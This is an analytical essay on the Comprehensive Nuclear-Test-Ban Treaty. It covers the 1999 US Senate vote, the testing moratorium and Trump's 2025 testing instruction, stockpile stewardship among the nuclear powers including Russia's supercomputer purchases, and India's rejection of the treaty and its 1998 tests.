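The treaty waited in the Senate for two years. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the Senate had dealt with changes to a missile defence treaty and with the Kyoto climate agreement. Democrats kept demanding action, and at the end of September 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted. Committees held most of the hearings over just a few days in early October.

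Schlesinger made his case again, and five other former defence secretaries joined him in a letter against the treaty. William Cohen, then defence secretary, and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in favour of it. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said in a joint statement that they were confident a fully supported stewardship programme would let them maintain the arsenal without tests, though they could not guarantee it. If the programme failed, the president could use his promised right to withdraw from the treaty.

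On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present", according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required two thirds.

Doubts about stewardship were one reason for opposing the treaty. Many opponents also thought the United States could not detect very small tests by other countries, and someone might oppose the treaty for this reason even if stewardship worked perfectly. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, signed the joint statement expressing confidence in stewardship, but he also told senators that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of what anyone could detect. Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican who had supported many arms control agreements, gave both weak verification and the unproven stewardship programme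 as reasons for voting no.

Party conflict also played a large part. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it. The House had impeached Clinton ten months earlier, and many Republicans did not trust him. Kyl had spent months quietly gathering votes against the treaty before Lott made his offer. But Kyl and others had been making the stewardship argument since 1995, before the Senate had a treaty to consider, so it was more than an excuse.

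The treaty probably lost some votes because of the hurried timetable. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives would not give it. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the senator who voted "present", was protesting the rush. But more time might not have been enough. Even if every senator who signed the letter had voted for the treaty, it would still have been five votes short.

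### A moratorium without a treaty

Every president since the defeat has kept the moratorium on testing, although officials in the first Trump administration discussed ending it. According to May 2020 press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, supporters of a test thought it could help in negotiations with Russia and China. They saw it as a way to put pressure on other governments, a use of testing that stewardship was never meant to replace.

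The government has also kept the ability to test, as Clinton promised, though resuming would be slow. In 1993 Clinton set a goal of being able to resume within two to three years of a decision, and this remains the target. The current plan is to take a weapon from the stockpile and explode it with limited instruments within 36 months. The government has not funded readiness as a separate programme since fiscal year 2010, and relies on subcritical experiments and other work to maintain the necessary skills. Safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than technical preparations, and the president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

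A quick test of this kind would show that one old weapon still exploded, but with few instruments it would add much less to scientists' understanding of how weapons age. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration said in August 2024 that the United States had "no technical reasons" to test.

### Trump's instruction of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping of China in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately. The instruction was hard to interpret because the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, conducts nuclear test explosions. The Pentagon tests the missiles that carry the weapons, and no test ban restricts those missile tests.

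Officials played down the prospect of explosive tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "system tests" without a nuclear explosion, which would check the other parts of a weapon, as the laboratories already do. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to lead Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing that he did not presume the president meant explosive tests, and that neither Russia nor China was conducting them. But Trump said in a television interview that both countries were secretly testing underground and that the United States would test as others did.

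The United States had made similar accusations before. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia has conducted experiments with more than zero yield, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department was more cautious about China in its 2024 report, where it complained of a lack of openness. The Pentagon described possible preparations to use China's Lop Nur test site year-round.

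The charge against China became much more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied it. The test-ban treaty's organisation said its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but that they were too weak for it to identify the cause from those data alone. The public evidence therefore neither confirms nor disproves the accusation. US officials may have secret intelligence that settles the matter, but other governments and most voters cannot judge it.

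Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that month that testing on an equal basis would not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and that Russia and China had set the standard. If the United States matched the tests it accuses them of, it would conduct explosions in roughly the range that the Pentagon wanted to keep in 1995.

By late 2026 the United States had still not conducted an explosive test and was discussing a different response with China. CNN reported on 6 October that the two governments had talked about visiting each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which summarises the report, says that China raised the idea and that the visits could include the US weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports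 that the Trump administration is now pushing for the visits.

The talks are at an early stage. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes them as informal contacts, mostly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It says the two sides have also discussed test sites, and adds that Reuters could not confirm CNN's report. Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to a US official cited in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. China still refuses talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

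Visits could reduce suspicion, but a guided tour cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. In the summary of its 1995 report, printed in the Congressional Record, JASON concluded that monitoring very small tests would require inspectors and instruments on site, with the host country's cooperation. The instruments could measure the neutrons from an experiment without revealing the bomb's design. Such monitoring would go much further than anything the two governments are known to have discussed.

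### Who would gain if everyone tested

Opponents of testing now cite the success of stewardship as an argument for restraint. The United States has conducted far more tests than Russia or China and has much better computers to use the results. One analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that if the United States resumed testing, both rivals would do the same and catch up. Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary, said a test had no scientific or military justification.

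Supporters of testing reply that restraint does not preserve this lead if rivals are already secretly testing. Some also want new kinds of weapons. In a 2024 article, a former official from the first Trump administration called for tests of new designs so that the United States could stay ahead of Russia and China combined. The argument for testing new designs is stronger than the one for testing old warheads, because stewardship gives much less assurance about a design unlike any the country has exploded.

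Proof that Russia or China had conducted small tests would not show that the United States should do the same. JASON concluded in 1995 that tests too small to start boosting would be of limited value to the United States. A country with fewer past tests, such as China, has more to learn from small tests. American tests would not undo what China had learned, and they would give it a public excuse to conduct larger tests. They might pressure China to accept monitoring, but the U.S. government could try to negotiate monitoring first.

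The long moratorium shows that presidents of both parties have been willing to rely on stewardship from one year to the next. It is weaker evidence about a permanent ban, because senators voting on the treaty had to judge whether an unfinished programme would still work and be funded decades later. Presidents have also had other reasons not to test, including the likely reaction abroad and opposition in Nevada.

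It is also unclear from the Senate votes whether a proven programme would have won the 19 more votes the treaty needed, since many opponents also had objections about verification. In his January 2001 review for Clinton, Shalikashvili proposed making the commitment feel less permanent by having the Senate and the administration jointly review the treaty ten years after ratification and at regular intervals after that. The president would be prepared to withdraw if grave doubts remained. The Senate has never voted on the treaty with that condition attached.

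## Russia, France, Britain and China: who had a substitute for testing

If a substitute for testing made the ban acceptable, the other four recognised nuclear powers should have sought one before signing, or asked for one in return. France, China and Russia did something like this. France resumed testing in 1995 and China continued until July 1996, both partly to prepare for a future without tests, and Russia tried to buy American computers. Britain had less to decide because it could not test without American permission.

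All four signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the same day as the United States.

| Country | Tests | Last test | Substitute in 1996 | Yield it first wanted to allow | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 715 | 1990 | Data from past tests, weak computers | 10 tons | 2000, revoked 2023 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Simulation programme under development | 100 to 300 tons | 1998 |
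| Britain | 45 | 1991 | Other methods under development | About 45 kilograms | 1998 |
| China | 45 or 46 | July 1996 | Early plans, basic facilities | Perhaps 500 tons | Never |

Rebecca Johnson pieced the yields together from reports of private talks among the five powers. They give the claim some support. American negotiators, who had the most advanced stewardship programme, asked to keep only four-pound experiments, while France and China had unfinished work and wanted the largest exceptions. But the Pentagon also wanted 500 tons, and a government may open with a high demand to have something to concede. The ratifications fit the claim less well, because neither the United States, which had the best substitute, nor China, which probably had the weakest, has ratified.

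Four countries are too few to settle the question, especially since they all faced the same 1996 deadline and the same complaints from states without nuclear weapons. All four signed, so the comparison cannot show what a nuclear power would do if it had no substitute at all. Their weapons programmes are also secret, so outsiders know more about what officials asked for than about what the laboratories could do.

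### Russia's American computers

The Soviet Union stopped testing for reasons that had little to do with simulation. A popular movement in Kazakhstan forced the closure of the main test site, the remaining site, in the Arctic, was expensive, and the economy was close to collapse. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1991, the country already had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons.

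A permanent ban was harder to accept. Russia formally agreed to zero yield only on 14 May 1996, nine months after Clinton. Its ambassador in Geneva said Russia would need "nuclear stockpile stewardship activities" and listed conditions much like Clinton's Safeguards, including the ability to resume testing and a right to withdraw. However, Russia did not have computers comparable to the American ones.

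Russia had already begun trying to buy powerful computers. In the autumn of 1995 two American companies, named in press reports as IBM and Convex, applied for licences to sell such machines to Russia's weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, for the stated purpose of modelling pollution. According to *Export Controls*, Harold Johnson's 1997 testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to O'Leary in early summer 1996 to complain about American export restrictions. He also asked to discuss buying another Convex computer, more powerful than any known to be in Russia. When O'Leary asked what it was for, he said that it would help to maintain the nuclear stockpile, and that the other machines were for civilian work.

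The Commerce Department returned the applications in October 1996, saying it had too little information about how the laboratories would use the computers. This blocked the sales, though it was not formally a refusal. In December the State Department told the Russian ministry that the sales would break a policy against exporting such machines to anyone who supported nuclear weapons work.

By then Russia had some of the computers it wanted. In September 1996, the month Russia signed the treaty, Silicon Graphics sent four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 16 to Arzamas-16. Neither company had a licence. Mikhailov announced the purchases at a press conference on 13 January 1997. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that he publicised them deliberately and that Russia wanted the machines to simulate nuclear explosions.

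Russian officials said the IBM system was ten times as powerful as anything they had used before. It was rated at 10 billion theoretical operations a second. The American laboratories were aiming for 100 trillion within ten years, roughly 10,000 times as many, although the two measures are not identical. The purchase did not come close to giving Russia an American-style programme.

### Did Washington promise the machines?

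Vladislav Petrov, a spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry, said Moscow had signed the test ban on the understanding that it would get American technology for simulated tests. "The Indians said we would be cheated," he complained, in remarks reprinted in Outlook India's *Access Denied*. He added that Russia could resume live tests if it had no other choice, though he thought this unlikely. Clinton administration officials denied making such a promise.

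The public evidence makes a formal promise look doubtful, though it does not settle the matter. The conditions Russia announced in May 1996, as Rebecca Johnson lists them, did not mention foreign computers. In his letter that summer, Mikhailov asked to begin discussing a sale, which would be odd if Russia already had a promise. Russian officials may still have had good reason to hope for help. Russian and US experts had been meeting since December 1995 to discuss scientific cooperation on maintaining their weapons under a test ban. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, had even raised the possibility of exchanging information about simulation with China.

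The American investigation ended in July 1998, when IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty and admitted it had "reason to believe" that Arzamas-16 would use the computers for nuclear or military purposes. According to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*, the subsidiary had sold the 16 machines and a seventeenth for $2.1 million, so the penalty was about four times the value of the sale. The Silicon Graphics case was still open then. Russia refused to return the 16 IBM machines and said it did not know where the seventeenth was.

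The two governments settled the matter in September 1999. Russia kept the 16 computers but moved them from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports. The laboratory had been able to use them for up to three years.

### Relying on a substitute and restricting its export

The United States had good reasons to refuse the licences. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a weapons laboratory was using a computer to maintain old warheads or to design new ones. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), published six days after Russia signed, raised the concern that Russia might use the computers for other nuclear activities. Petrov's remarks gave this concern some support, since he reportedly expected American technology to let Russia upgrade its arsenal.

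US policy allowed cooperation on the safety and security of Russian weapons if the work was unclassified and did not improve the weapons' performance. But Los Alamos defined performance as essentially the same as reliability. The United States would therefore help Russia prevent accidents and thefts, but not find out whether its weapons still worked. At home, American officials were defending the test ban on the grounds that stewardship could be used to determine whether US weapons still worked.

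This made the ban less equal in practice than on paper and gave Russian officials a grievance, but Russia still signed without the licences and ratified in 2000. A leading country can apparently withhold a substitute for testing and still get a rival's agreement, at least when the rival has other reasons to agree and more than 700 past tests to draw on. Russia remains a signatory, though it revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, which had never ratified.

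The export controls were also hard to maintain as computers improved. In October 1995 the Clinton administration required a licence to sell Russian military users computers that ran faster than 2 billion operations a second. By 1999 it was proposing to raise that limit to 6.5 billion. The limit for civilian users would rise from 7 billion to 12.3 billion, which was above the rating of the IBM system that had caused the dispute.

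### France's last six tests

France had the clearest plan for replacing tests. At the start of the negotiations it said it would need to maintain its weapons through new technology, including "the acquisition of simulation capabilities". It had not yet perfected these capabilities, and Rebecca Johnson saw the statement as an early sign that France would test again before a ban took effect. French diplomats then delayed major decisions for more than a year, until after the presidential election of May 1995.

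In June the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end its moratorium, begun in 1992, and conduct up to eight tests between September 1995 and May 1996. According to Johnson, the aim was to prepare the laboratories to maintain the arsenal without testing. France accepted a zero-yield ban in August, before the first of these tests, so it knew they would be its last.

In response to the decision, Australia froze some defence cooperation, Japan called it a betrayal of trust, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French goods. French wine producers complained that their government was doing too little to limit the damage. France went ahead anyway, which suggests that it badly wanted the results, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the data was used for simulation and how much for finishing particular warheads.

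France stopped after six tests and promised to dismantle its Pacific test sites. This was a stronger commitment than the United States or Russia had made, since both had insisted on keeping the ability to resume testing. France later built its own large fusion laser, the Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux.

France fits the claim best of the four countries. It delayed the treaty, collected the test data it thought it needed, and then signed and ratified. But simulation explains the timing of the tests better than it explains why France accepted zero yield. Chirac's government had not expected such strong protests abroad, and accepting a complete ban was one way to calm them.

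### Britain and the Nevada site

Britain had depended on the Nevada test site since 1962. When Congress suspended American tests in 1992, a British device was already in a shaft there, and Britain planned at least two more tests. British officials lobbied with allies in the Pentagon and the American laboratories to end the moratorium. They failed, and Britain had to finish the warhead for its Trident submarine missiles without the tests.

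In June 1994 a British defence minister said the government now aimed to "use and develop alternative technologies". Britain was looking for a substitute because it had lost access to testing, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. The government also did not seem satisfied with the alternatives. In Geneva it asked for a right to conduct safety tests in exceptional circumstances, and France suggested one every five or ten years. Both countries dropped the idea in April 1995. That summer another defence minister still refused to rule out British tests if the United States lifted its moratorium.

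Washington told London about the zero-yield decision just before Clinton announced it. British defence officials were furious, Johnson writes, but in September the government accepted zero yield on the same conditions as the United States. Britain's decision is poor evidence about whether a country needs a substitute before it gives up testing, because Britain would probably have had to stop even without one.

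### China's race to finish

China had been preparing for a ban for a decade. According to Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, its weapons scientists warned the leadership in 1986 that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree to stop testing. They proposed speeding up China's tests to complete their warhead designs, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved and funded the plan. In 1993 the American environmental group NRDC recorded a Chinese view that "only a few" more tests were needed to finish work on insensitive high explosive, though the scientists were not sure they could finish by 1996.

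*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes two visits Hecker made in 1994, when he directed Los Alamos. In March a senior official of China's weapons academy told him that China would certainly sign the treaty, but only after a few more tests. In October scientists at the academy said they were developing their own form of stockpile stewardship, similar to the American one. Hecker found their facilities quite primitive, but the scientists had clearly studied what other countries were planning to build. They told him that the time left before the treaty was crucial, especially for tests to make their weapons safer.

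That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a device at the Lop Nur test site. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose 2025 book Hecker cites, writes that the test demonstrated key principles for second-generation warheads, which later let China put several on one missile. China says it demonstrated insensitive high explosive in its last test, on 29 July 1996. The final tests were therefore meant to improve the weapons as well as make them safer. Zhang also found that China conducted two tests at once in June 1996, which brings its total to 46.

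In Beijing in October 1994, Perry tried to persuade China to stop testing and suggested computer simulation as a substitute. The Los Angeles Times' *China Plans ‘a Few More’ Nuclear Tests* (1994) reports that a senior Chinese official said his government was interested in American help with this. But he expected countries without nuclear weapons to object, because they saw simulation as another form of proliferation.

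The weapons academy also gave Hecker a list of subjects for cooperation, including laser fusion, shock waves and computational physics, all of which American stewardship relied on. As with Russia, American officials were more willing to discuss these substitutes for testing than to share them. They worried about espionage and about China's links to Pakistan and North Korea, and the State Department restricted the first joint projects to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. The programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

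China therefore signed with less to replace testing than the United States, Russia or France had. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a paper published by Stanford University, concluded that the ban would constrain China's programme more than the others. China's decision to sign counts against a general rule that nuclear powers give up testing only when they have a good substitute. However, China made sure to complete important tests first, so it had less need for a substitute.

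China also had other reasons to sign. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, another Stanford paper, says that China wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and already had an effective force for self-defence. The paper is favourable to China throughout, but the second reason is plausible, since a country that wants only to be able to retaliate has less use for new designs.

### Did the ban freeze China's programme?

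Hecker thought the test ban mainly froze China's weapons programme. He told Richard Rhodes in an interview that Russia mattered much less, because it already had every kind of weapon it needed and was struggling with the same ageing problems as the United States. China had far fewer weapons and less advanced technology, and even stolen American designs would be of limited use to it if it could not test them. Hecker said he would not go back to six to ten American tests a year, because that would give China a licence to test as well.

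That was around 2001, and "froze" now seems too strong for the programme as a whole. Hecker himself wrote in July 2026 that China was becoming a near-peer of Russia and the United States. A test ban does not limit how many warheads a country builds, and China had tested important features of its modern warheads before it signed.

The ban probably still restricts new Chinese designs, because China has few past tests to draw on, as Kulacki argues in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. If China tested secretly in 2020, as the United States alleges, even this restriction has been weaker than Hecker supposed.

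## India: rejecting the treaty and testing in 1998

France and China finished their tests and then signed the treaty. India, which had tested only once, in 1974, refused to sign. In May 1998 it set off five nuclear devices, then offered to accept parts of the ban. India had complained that the treaty left the established nuclear powers free to simulate explosions, and one stated purpose of its tests was to learn to do the same.

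### From sponsor to opponent

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. In 1993 India sponsored a UN resolution in favour of a test ban with the United States and more than 100 other countries. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) describes India as still enthusiastic in 1994. India wanted to ban explosions of any size. Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria also asked to prohibit subcritical experiments, but India did not. It wanted the treaty to include certain "key" countries from the start, which suggests that it expected to join.

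India's position hardened after May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. India had never joined the treaty because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Indian officials and analysts were shocked that so many developing countries accepted a permanent extension without a firm promise of disarmament. In June, India proposed a wider test ban that would cover subcritical experiments.

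In January 1996, Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said the treaty must leave no loophole for refining weapons, with or without explosions, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). India also submitted three working papers that month. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, they linked the treaty to a timetable for disarmament and called for explicit language against improving weapons.

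On 20 June Ghose announced that India could not accept the treaty in its existing form. The conference worked by consensus, so India's objection in August stopped it from sending the text to the United Nations. Australia then took the text directly to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India, which declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

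### The freedom to simulate

The draft treaty banned any nuclear weapon "test explosion". Outlook India reported that India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover subcritical experiments, laboratory tests and computer simulation. Ghose argued that the treaty would not be comprehensive without this change.

Ghose explained the objection most fully in a speech on 20 August 1996, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She said the nuclear powers could use subcritical experiments, laser fusion and simulations based on their past tests to develop a fourth generation of weapons. She expected weapons development to continue in laboratories, just as it had continued underground after the 1963 treaty.

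Ghose also used the nuclear powers' new confidence against them. For years they had said they could not accept a ban because they needed tests to keep existing weapons safe and reliable. India had doubted this, she said, and "now we know that we were right". This was a little unfair to the American laboratory directors, who still would not guarantee that they could manage without tests. But it was reasonable to suspect that governments had agreed to give up testing because they no longer needed it much.

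Her prediction of a fourth generation of weapons was weaker. Design work could continue under the ban, as American and European critics also argued, but designers could be confident only in weapons close to those already tested. John Holum, who directed the US arms control agency, said the ban would severely limit or end several projects, including weapons designed to produce extra radiation or a stronger electromagnetic pulse. Holum was promoting the treaty, but the technical reviews broadly support him.

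India's proposal would have been very hard to enforce, because inspectors would have needed to watch weapons laboratories around the clock, and few governments would have allowed that. In 1993 India had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty, but by March 1996 it was arguing that the limits of verification should not restrict what the treaty banned. According to Mistry, India's negotiators thought the talks had already lost the balance between the treaty's scope and its verification, and they had too few people to work on both.

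The language in the treaty's preamble about constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons largely reflected what India had said that March. Thirteen countries from the neutral and non-aligned group wanted it to state that the treaty should end such improvement altogether, but the United States, Britain and France refused.

### A timetable for disarmament

India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period. Ghose said that India was not insisting on a particular number of years, but she wanted the commitment in the main articles because governments had ignored promises of disarmament in the preambles of earlier treaties. Ten days later Prakash Shah, India's ambassador to the United Nations, told reporters that India had asked only for a commitment in the preamble (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996).

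The five nuclear powers would not accept a timetable in either place. Holum warned that making one goal depend on the other was a sure way to fail at both. Pakistan's ambassador, replying to Ghose on 20 August, pointed out that India had not demanded a timetable when it sponsored the 1993 resolution. He was not neutral, and called India's nuclear policy hypocritical, but Mistry's review of Indian statements supports him about the timetable. In 1994 India had described a test ban as an early step towards disarmament, without making its support depend on the later steps.

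According to Shah, India had at first believed the nuclear powers were ready to take that step. The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave India some reason to change its mind, because countries without nuclear weapons could no longer press for disarmament by threatening to let the treaty expire.

### A treaty that needed India's ratification

India objected most strongly to the rule for bringing the treaty into force. The draft of May 1996 required ratification by 37 countries that hosted certain monitoring facilities, including India. Six days after announcing that it would not sign, India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later, the chairman of the talks produced a new draft with the present list of 44 countries, which also includes India.

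Britain, Russia and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, had insisted that the treaty take effect only after every country able to test had ratified it. Pakistan argued that a ban could not last if one country kept the right to test while its rivals gave theirs up. India proposed that the treaty instead take effect after any 65 ratifications, the rule used for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Shah complained that the negotiators had given a veto to 44 countries, including India, which had not asked for one.

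Indian officials said the rule violated their country's sovereignty. Legally this was an exaggeration, because India remained free not to sign, and the chairman said the rule imposed no obligations on countries outside the treaty. But the rule made India an obstacle to a treaty that most of the world wanted. India also feared sanctions, because the treaty provided for a conference on speeding up ratification if it had not taken effect after three years. The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, wrote that Washington did not read the text as allowing sanctions. India's foreign minister, Inder Gujral, replied that one government's promise could not settle a problem in a treaty among many. He also complained that negotiators had changed the supposedly final text to satisfy China about inspections but would not do the same for India.

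This rule helps explain why India blocked the text, but not why it refused to sign, since India had already refused before the rule appeared. Shah told the General Assembly that if the negotiators had dropped the rule, India would have stayed out of the treaty but let it go ahead.

### Five tests and a moratorium

In August 1996 Shah had also said that opposing the treaty did not mean India would end the restraint it had shown since 1974. A new government took office in March 1998, led by Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to have nuclear weapons. Less than two months later, the government ended that restraint by testing five devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The yields in the table are the ones India's scientists announced.

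| Date | Device | Announced yield |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Fission | About 12 kilotons |
| 11 May | Thermonuclear | About 43 kilotons |
| 11 May | Low-yield | 0.2 kilotons |
| 13 May | Low-yield | 0.5 kilotons |
| 13 May | Low-yield | 0.3 kilotons |

The Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998) contains the official announcements. After the first three explosions, the government said the data would help it design weapons of different yields and move towards "a sound computer simulation capability". Two days later, it gave simulation even more prominence, saying that two more tests were meant to provide data for "improved computer simulation of designs" and to make India capable of subcritical experiments.

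India had attacked the treaty for allowing this same work. In its announcement of 11 May, the government said that the tests might help it conduct subcritical experiments, then a few paragraphs later repeated its support for banning them. In an interview published the next day in Business Standard as *The Provocation, If You Like, Was Our Security*, a questioner noticed the contradiction and asked whether India was abandoning its principles. The official replied only that the tests would take Indian scientists towards simulation.

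A few days later, a journalist asked Rajagopala Chidambaram, who led India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether India could now develop weapons within the limits of the test ban treaty. "Good question. But no comment," he replied, according to a transcript in the Acronym Institute's *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May* (1998). At the same press conference, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the head of military research, said India had built its own supercomputer when other countries refused to sell it one. Russia's weapons laboratories had faced similar refusals.

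On 11 May the government offered to consider accepting "some of the undertakings" in the treaty, in return for unspecified steps by others. On 27 May Vajpayee told parliament that India would observe a voluntary moratorium on testing and was willing to make it legally binding. Pakistan tested its own devices the next day, but India did not respond with more tests. In September Vajpayee told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining the treaty, so that its entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999.

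India has kept its moratorium but has never signed the treaty. The US Senate's vote against it in October 1999 made it harder for the United States to press other countries to join.

### What six tests can buy

India now had data from six tests, including the one in 1974. The United States used about that many to develop a single new model of weapon. India's computers were also much weaker. Rajen's *Sub-Critical Nuclear Tests* (2003) reports that India's main nuclear research centre had built a machine from 84 ordinary processors that could perform 15 billion operations a second. The American laboratories had machines at least 1,000 times faster. Rajen thought the Indian machine was still useful, because earlier American designers had worked with computers of similar power.

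Rajen expected India to use subcritical experiments to make its weapons smaller, lighter and more powerful. One method is to test a version of a design with too little material to reach critical mass, the amount needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. If the full design would reach twice the critical mass, a version with 40 per cent of the material would reach only 0.8 times the critical mass. Scientists could still measure how the metal was compressed and compare the result with their calculations.

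Outsiders might struggle to tell such an experiment from a very small explosion. International seismic stations did not detect either of the tests on 13 May, and many scientists doubted that the devices had worked as India said. Indian scientists later published measurements of radioactive material from the site. Rajen accepted these as proof that a chain reaction had occurred, though they did not establish its size.

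The more important dispute is about the thermonuclear device. Chidambaram said its fission stage had about the same yield as the separate fission bomb, or roughly 12 kilotons. If the total was 43 kilotons, the second stage must have produced the other 31 or so. If that stage had failed completely, the explosion would have been about 12 kilotons, too small to show that India had a working hydrogen bomb.

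India exploded the thermonuclear device and the fission bomb at the same moment, about a kilometre apart, which made the result hard for others to check. Chidambaram said firing them together was simpler and prevented one explosion from damaging the other device, but he acknowledged that it had confused the seismic signals. Foreign scientists had no separate signal for the thermonuclear device, so they had to estimate the combined size of the explosions.

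Even a successful thermonuclear test would have provided limited evidence. Chidambaram said the team had restricted the yield to protect a village about five kilometres away, so scientists would have to extrapolate to larger yields. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it "unscientific" to build a deterrent on a single low-yield thermonuclear test, and said India would not rely on a missile after a single test.

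In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield, and argued that India should not sign the test ban. Chidambaram and other senior scientists rejected his account. Both sides had information that outsiders lack and reputations to protect.

In 1999 Chidambaram cited the excellent match between calculated and measured yields as proof that India could already simulate nuclear explosions. But if the thermonuclear yield was much lower than announced, a simulation that reproduced the announced figure would be wrong. A country with hundreds of tests can check a doubtful result against others, but India had only one thermonuclear test. Simulations based on India's few tests could therefore replace fission weapon tests much better than hydrogen bomb tests.

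### Would India have refused anyway?

Some evidence suggests that stewardship turned India against the treaty by making the ban look like a way for the nuclear powers to preserve their lead. India complained about subcritical experiments a year before it cited national security as a reason not to sign. Indian commentators shared the complaint. Jasjit Singh, quoted by Outlook India, said the treaty prepared the way for a new arms race in the quality of weapons by allowing non-explosive tests.

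But India had supported a test ban in 1994, when the American stewardship programme already existed and nobody had proposed giving it up. India asked for a broader ban in June 1995, two months before Clinton cited stewardship in accepting a zero-yield ban. The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995 better explains the timing. Many countries also regretted that the test ban allowed non-explosive work but signed it anyway, including Iran, which had asked for a ban on subcritical experiments before India did.

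Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, doubted that American testing mattered much to India. His doubt is a reason to think that a stricter American policy would not have changed India's decision. But it applies to only part of India's complaint in 1996, which was also about what the United States could do without testing.

Indian leaders later emphasised security. Vajpayee told parliament in 1998 that India had rejected the treaty mainly to keep its option to build nuclear weapons. In a letter to Clinton he pointed to the threat from China, which had defeated India in a war in 1962, and to Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Vajpayee wanted to present his tests as a continuation of earlier policy, but RFE/RL (1996) reported that the US negotiator Stephen Ledogar had also called India insincere and said it opposed the ban just to keep its nuclear option. In *Negotiating the CTBT*,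 Ghose gave both disarmament and national security as reasons. More recently, Patil and Kumar have emphasised India's worsening security and its wish to avoid a discriminatory system.

But a sudden increase in the danger from China cannot explain India's change of position. In March 1996 India was still telling the Geneva conference that it did not need nuclear weapons for its security, but by June it was citing the weapons programmes of "countries around us". Relations with China had been improving, and the two governments had agreed in 1993 to respect the existing line of control on their disputed border. A long-term fear of China could still have mattered, since a test ban would have made it harder for India to catch up.

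Between March and June, India had held an election. The Congress party lost power, a BJP government lasted less than two weeks, and a weak coalition took over. No major party supported the treaty, and Indian newspapers often described it as American pressure on India. Mistry thinks a government with a secure majority could have signed, especially if the text had been ready in 1994 or early 1995. If he is right, India could have accepted even a treaty that did not restrict simulation.

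Scientists also wanted to test while they still could. In December 1995 American officials said satellites had detected possible test preparations at Pokhran. Koch (1996), in *Nuclear Testing in South Asia and the CTBT*, reported doubts about the yield and reliability of the 1974 device, and quoted the director of India's main nuclear research centre as saying that tests were "vital to validate theoretical models". A December 1995 poll found that 62 per cent of Indians approved of testing to develop a nuclear weapon. Koch thought India might test and agree to sign the treaty at the same time, which is close to what it offered in 1998.

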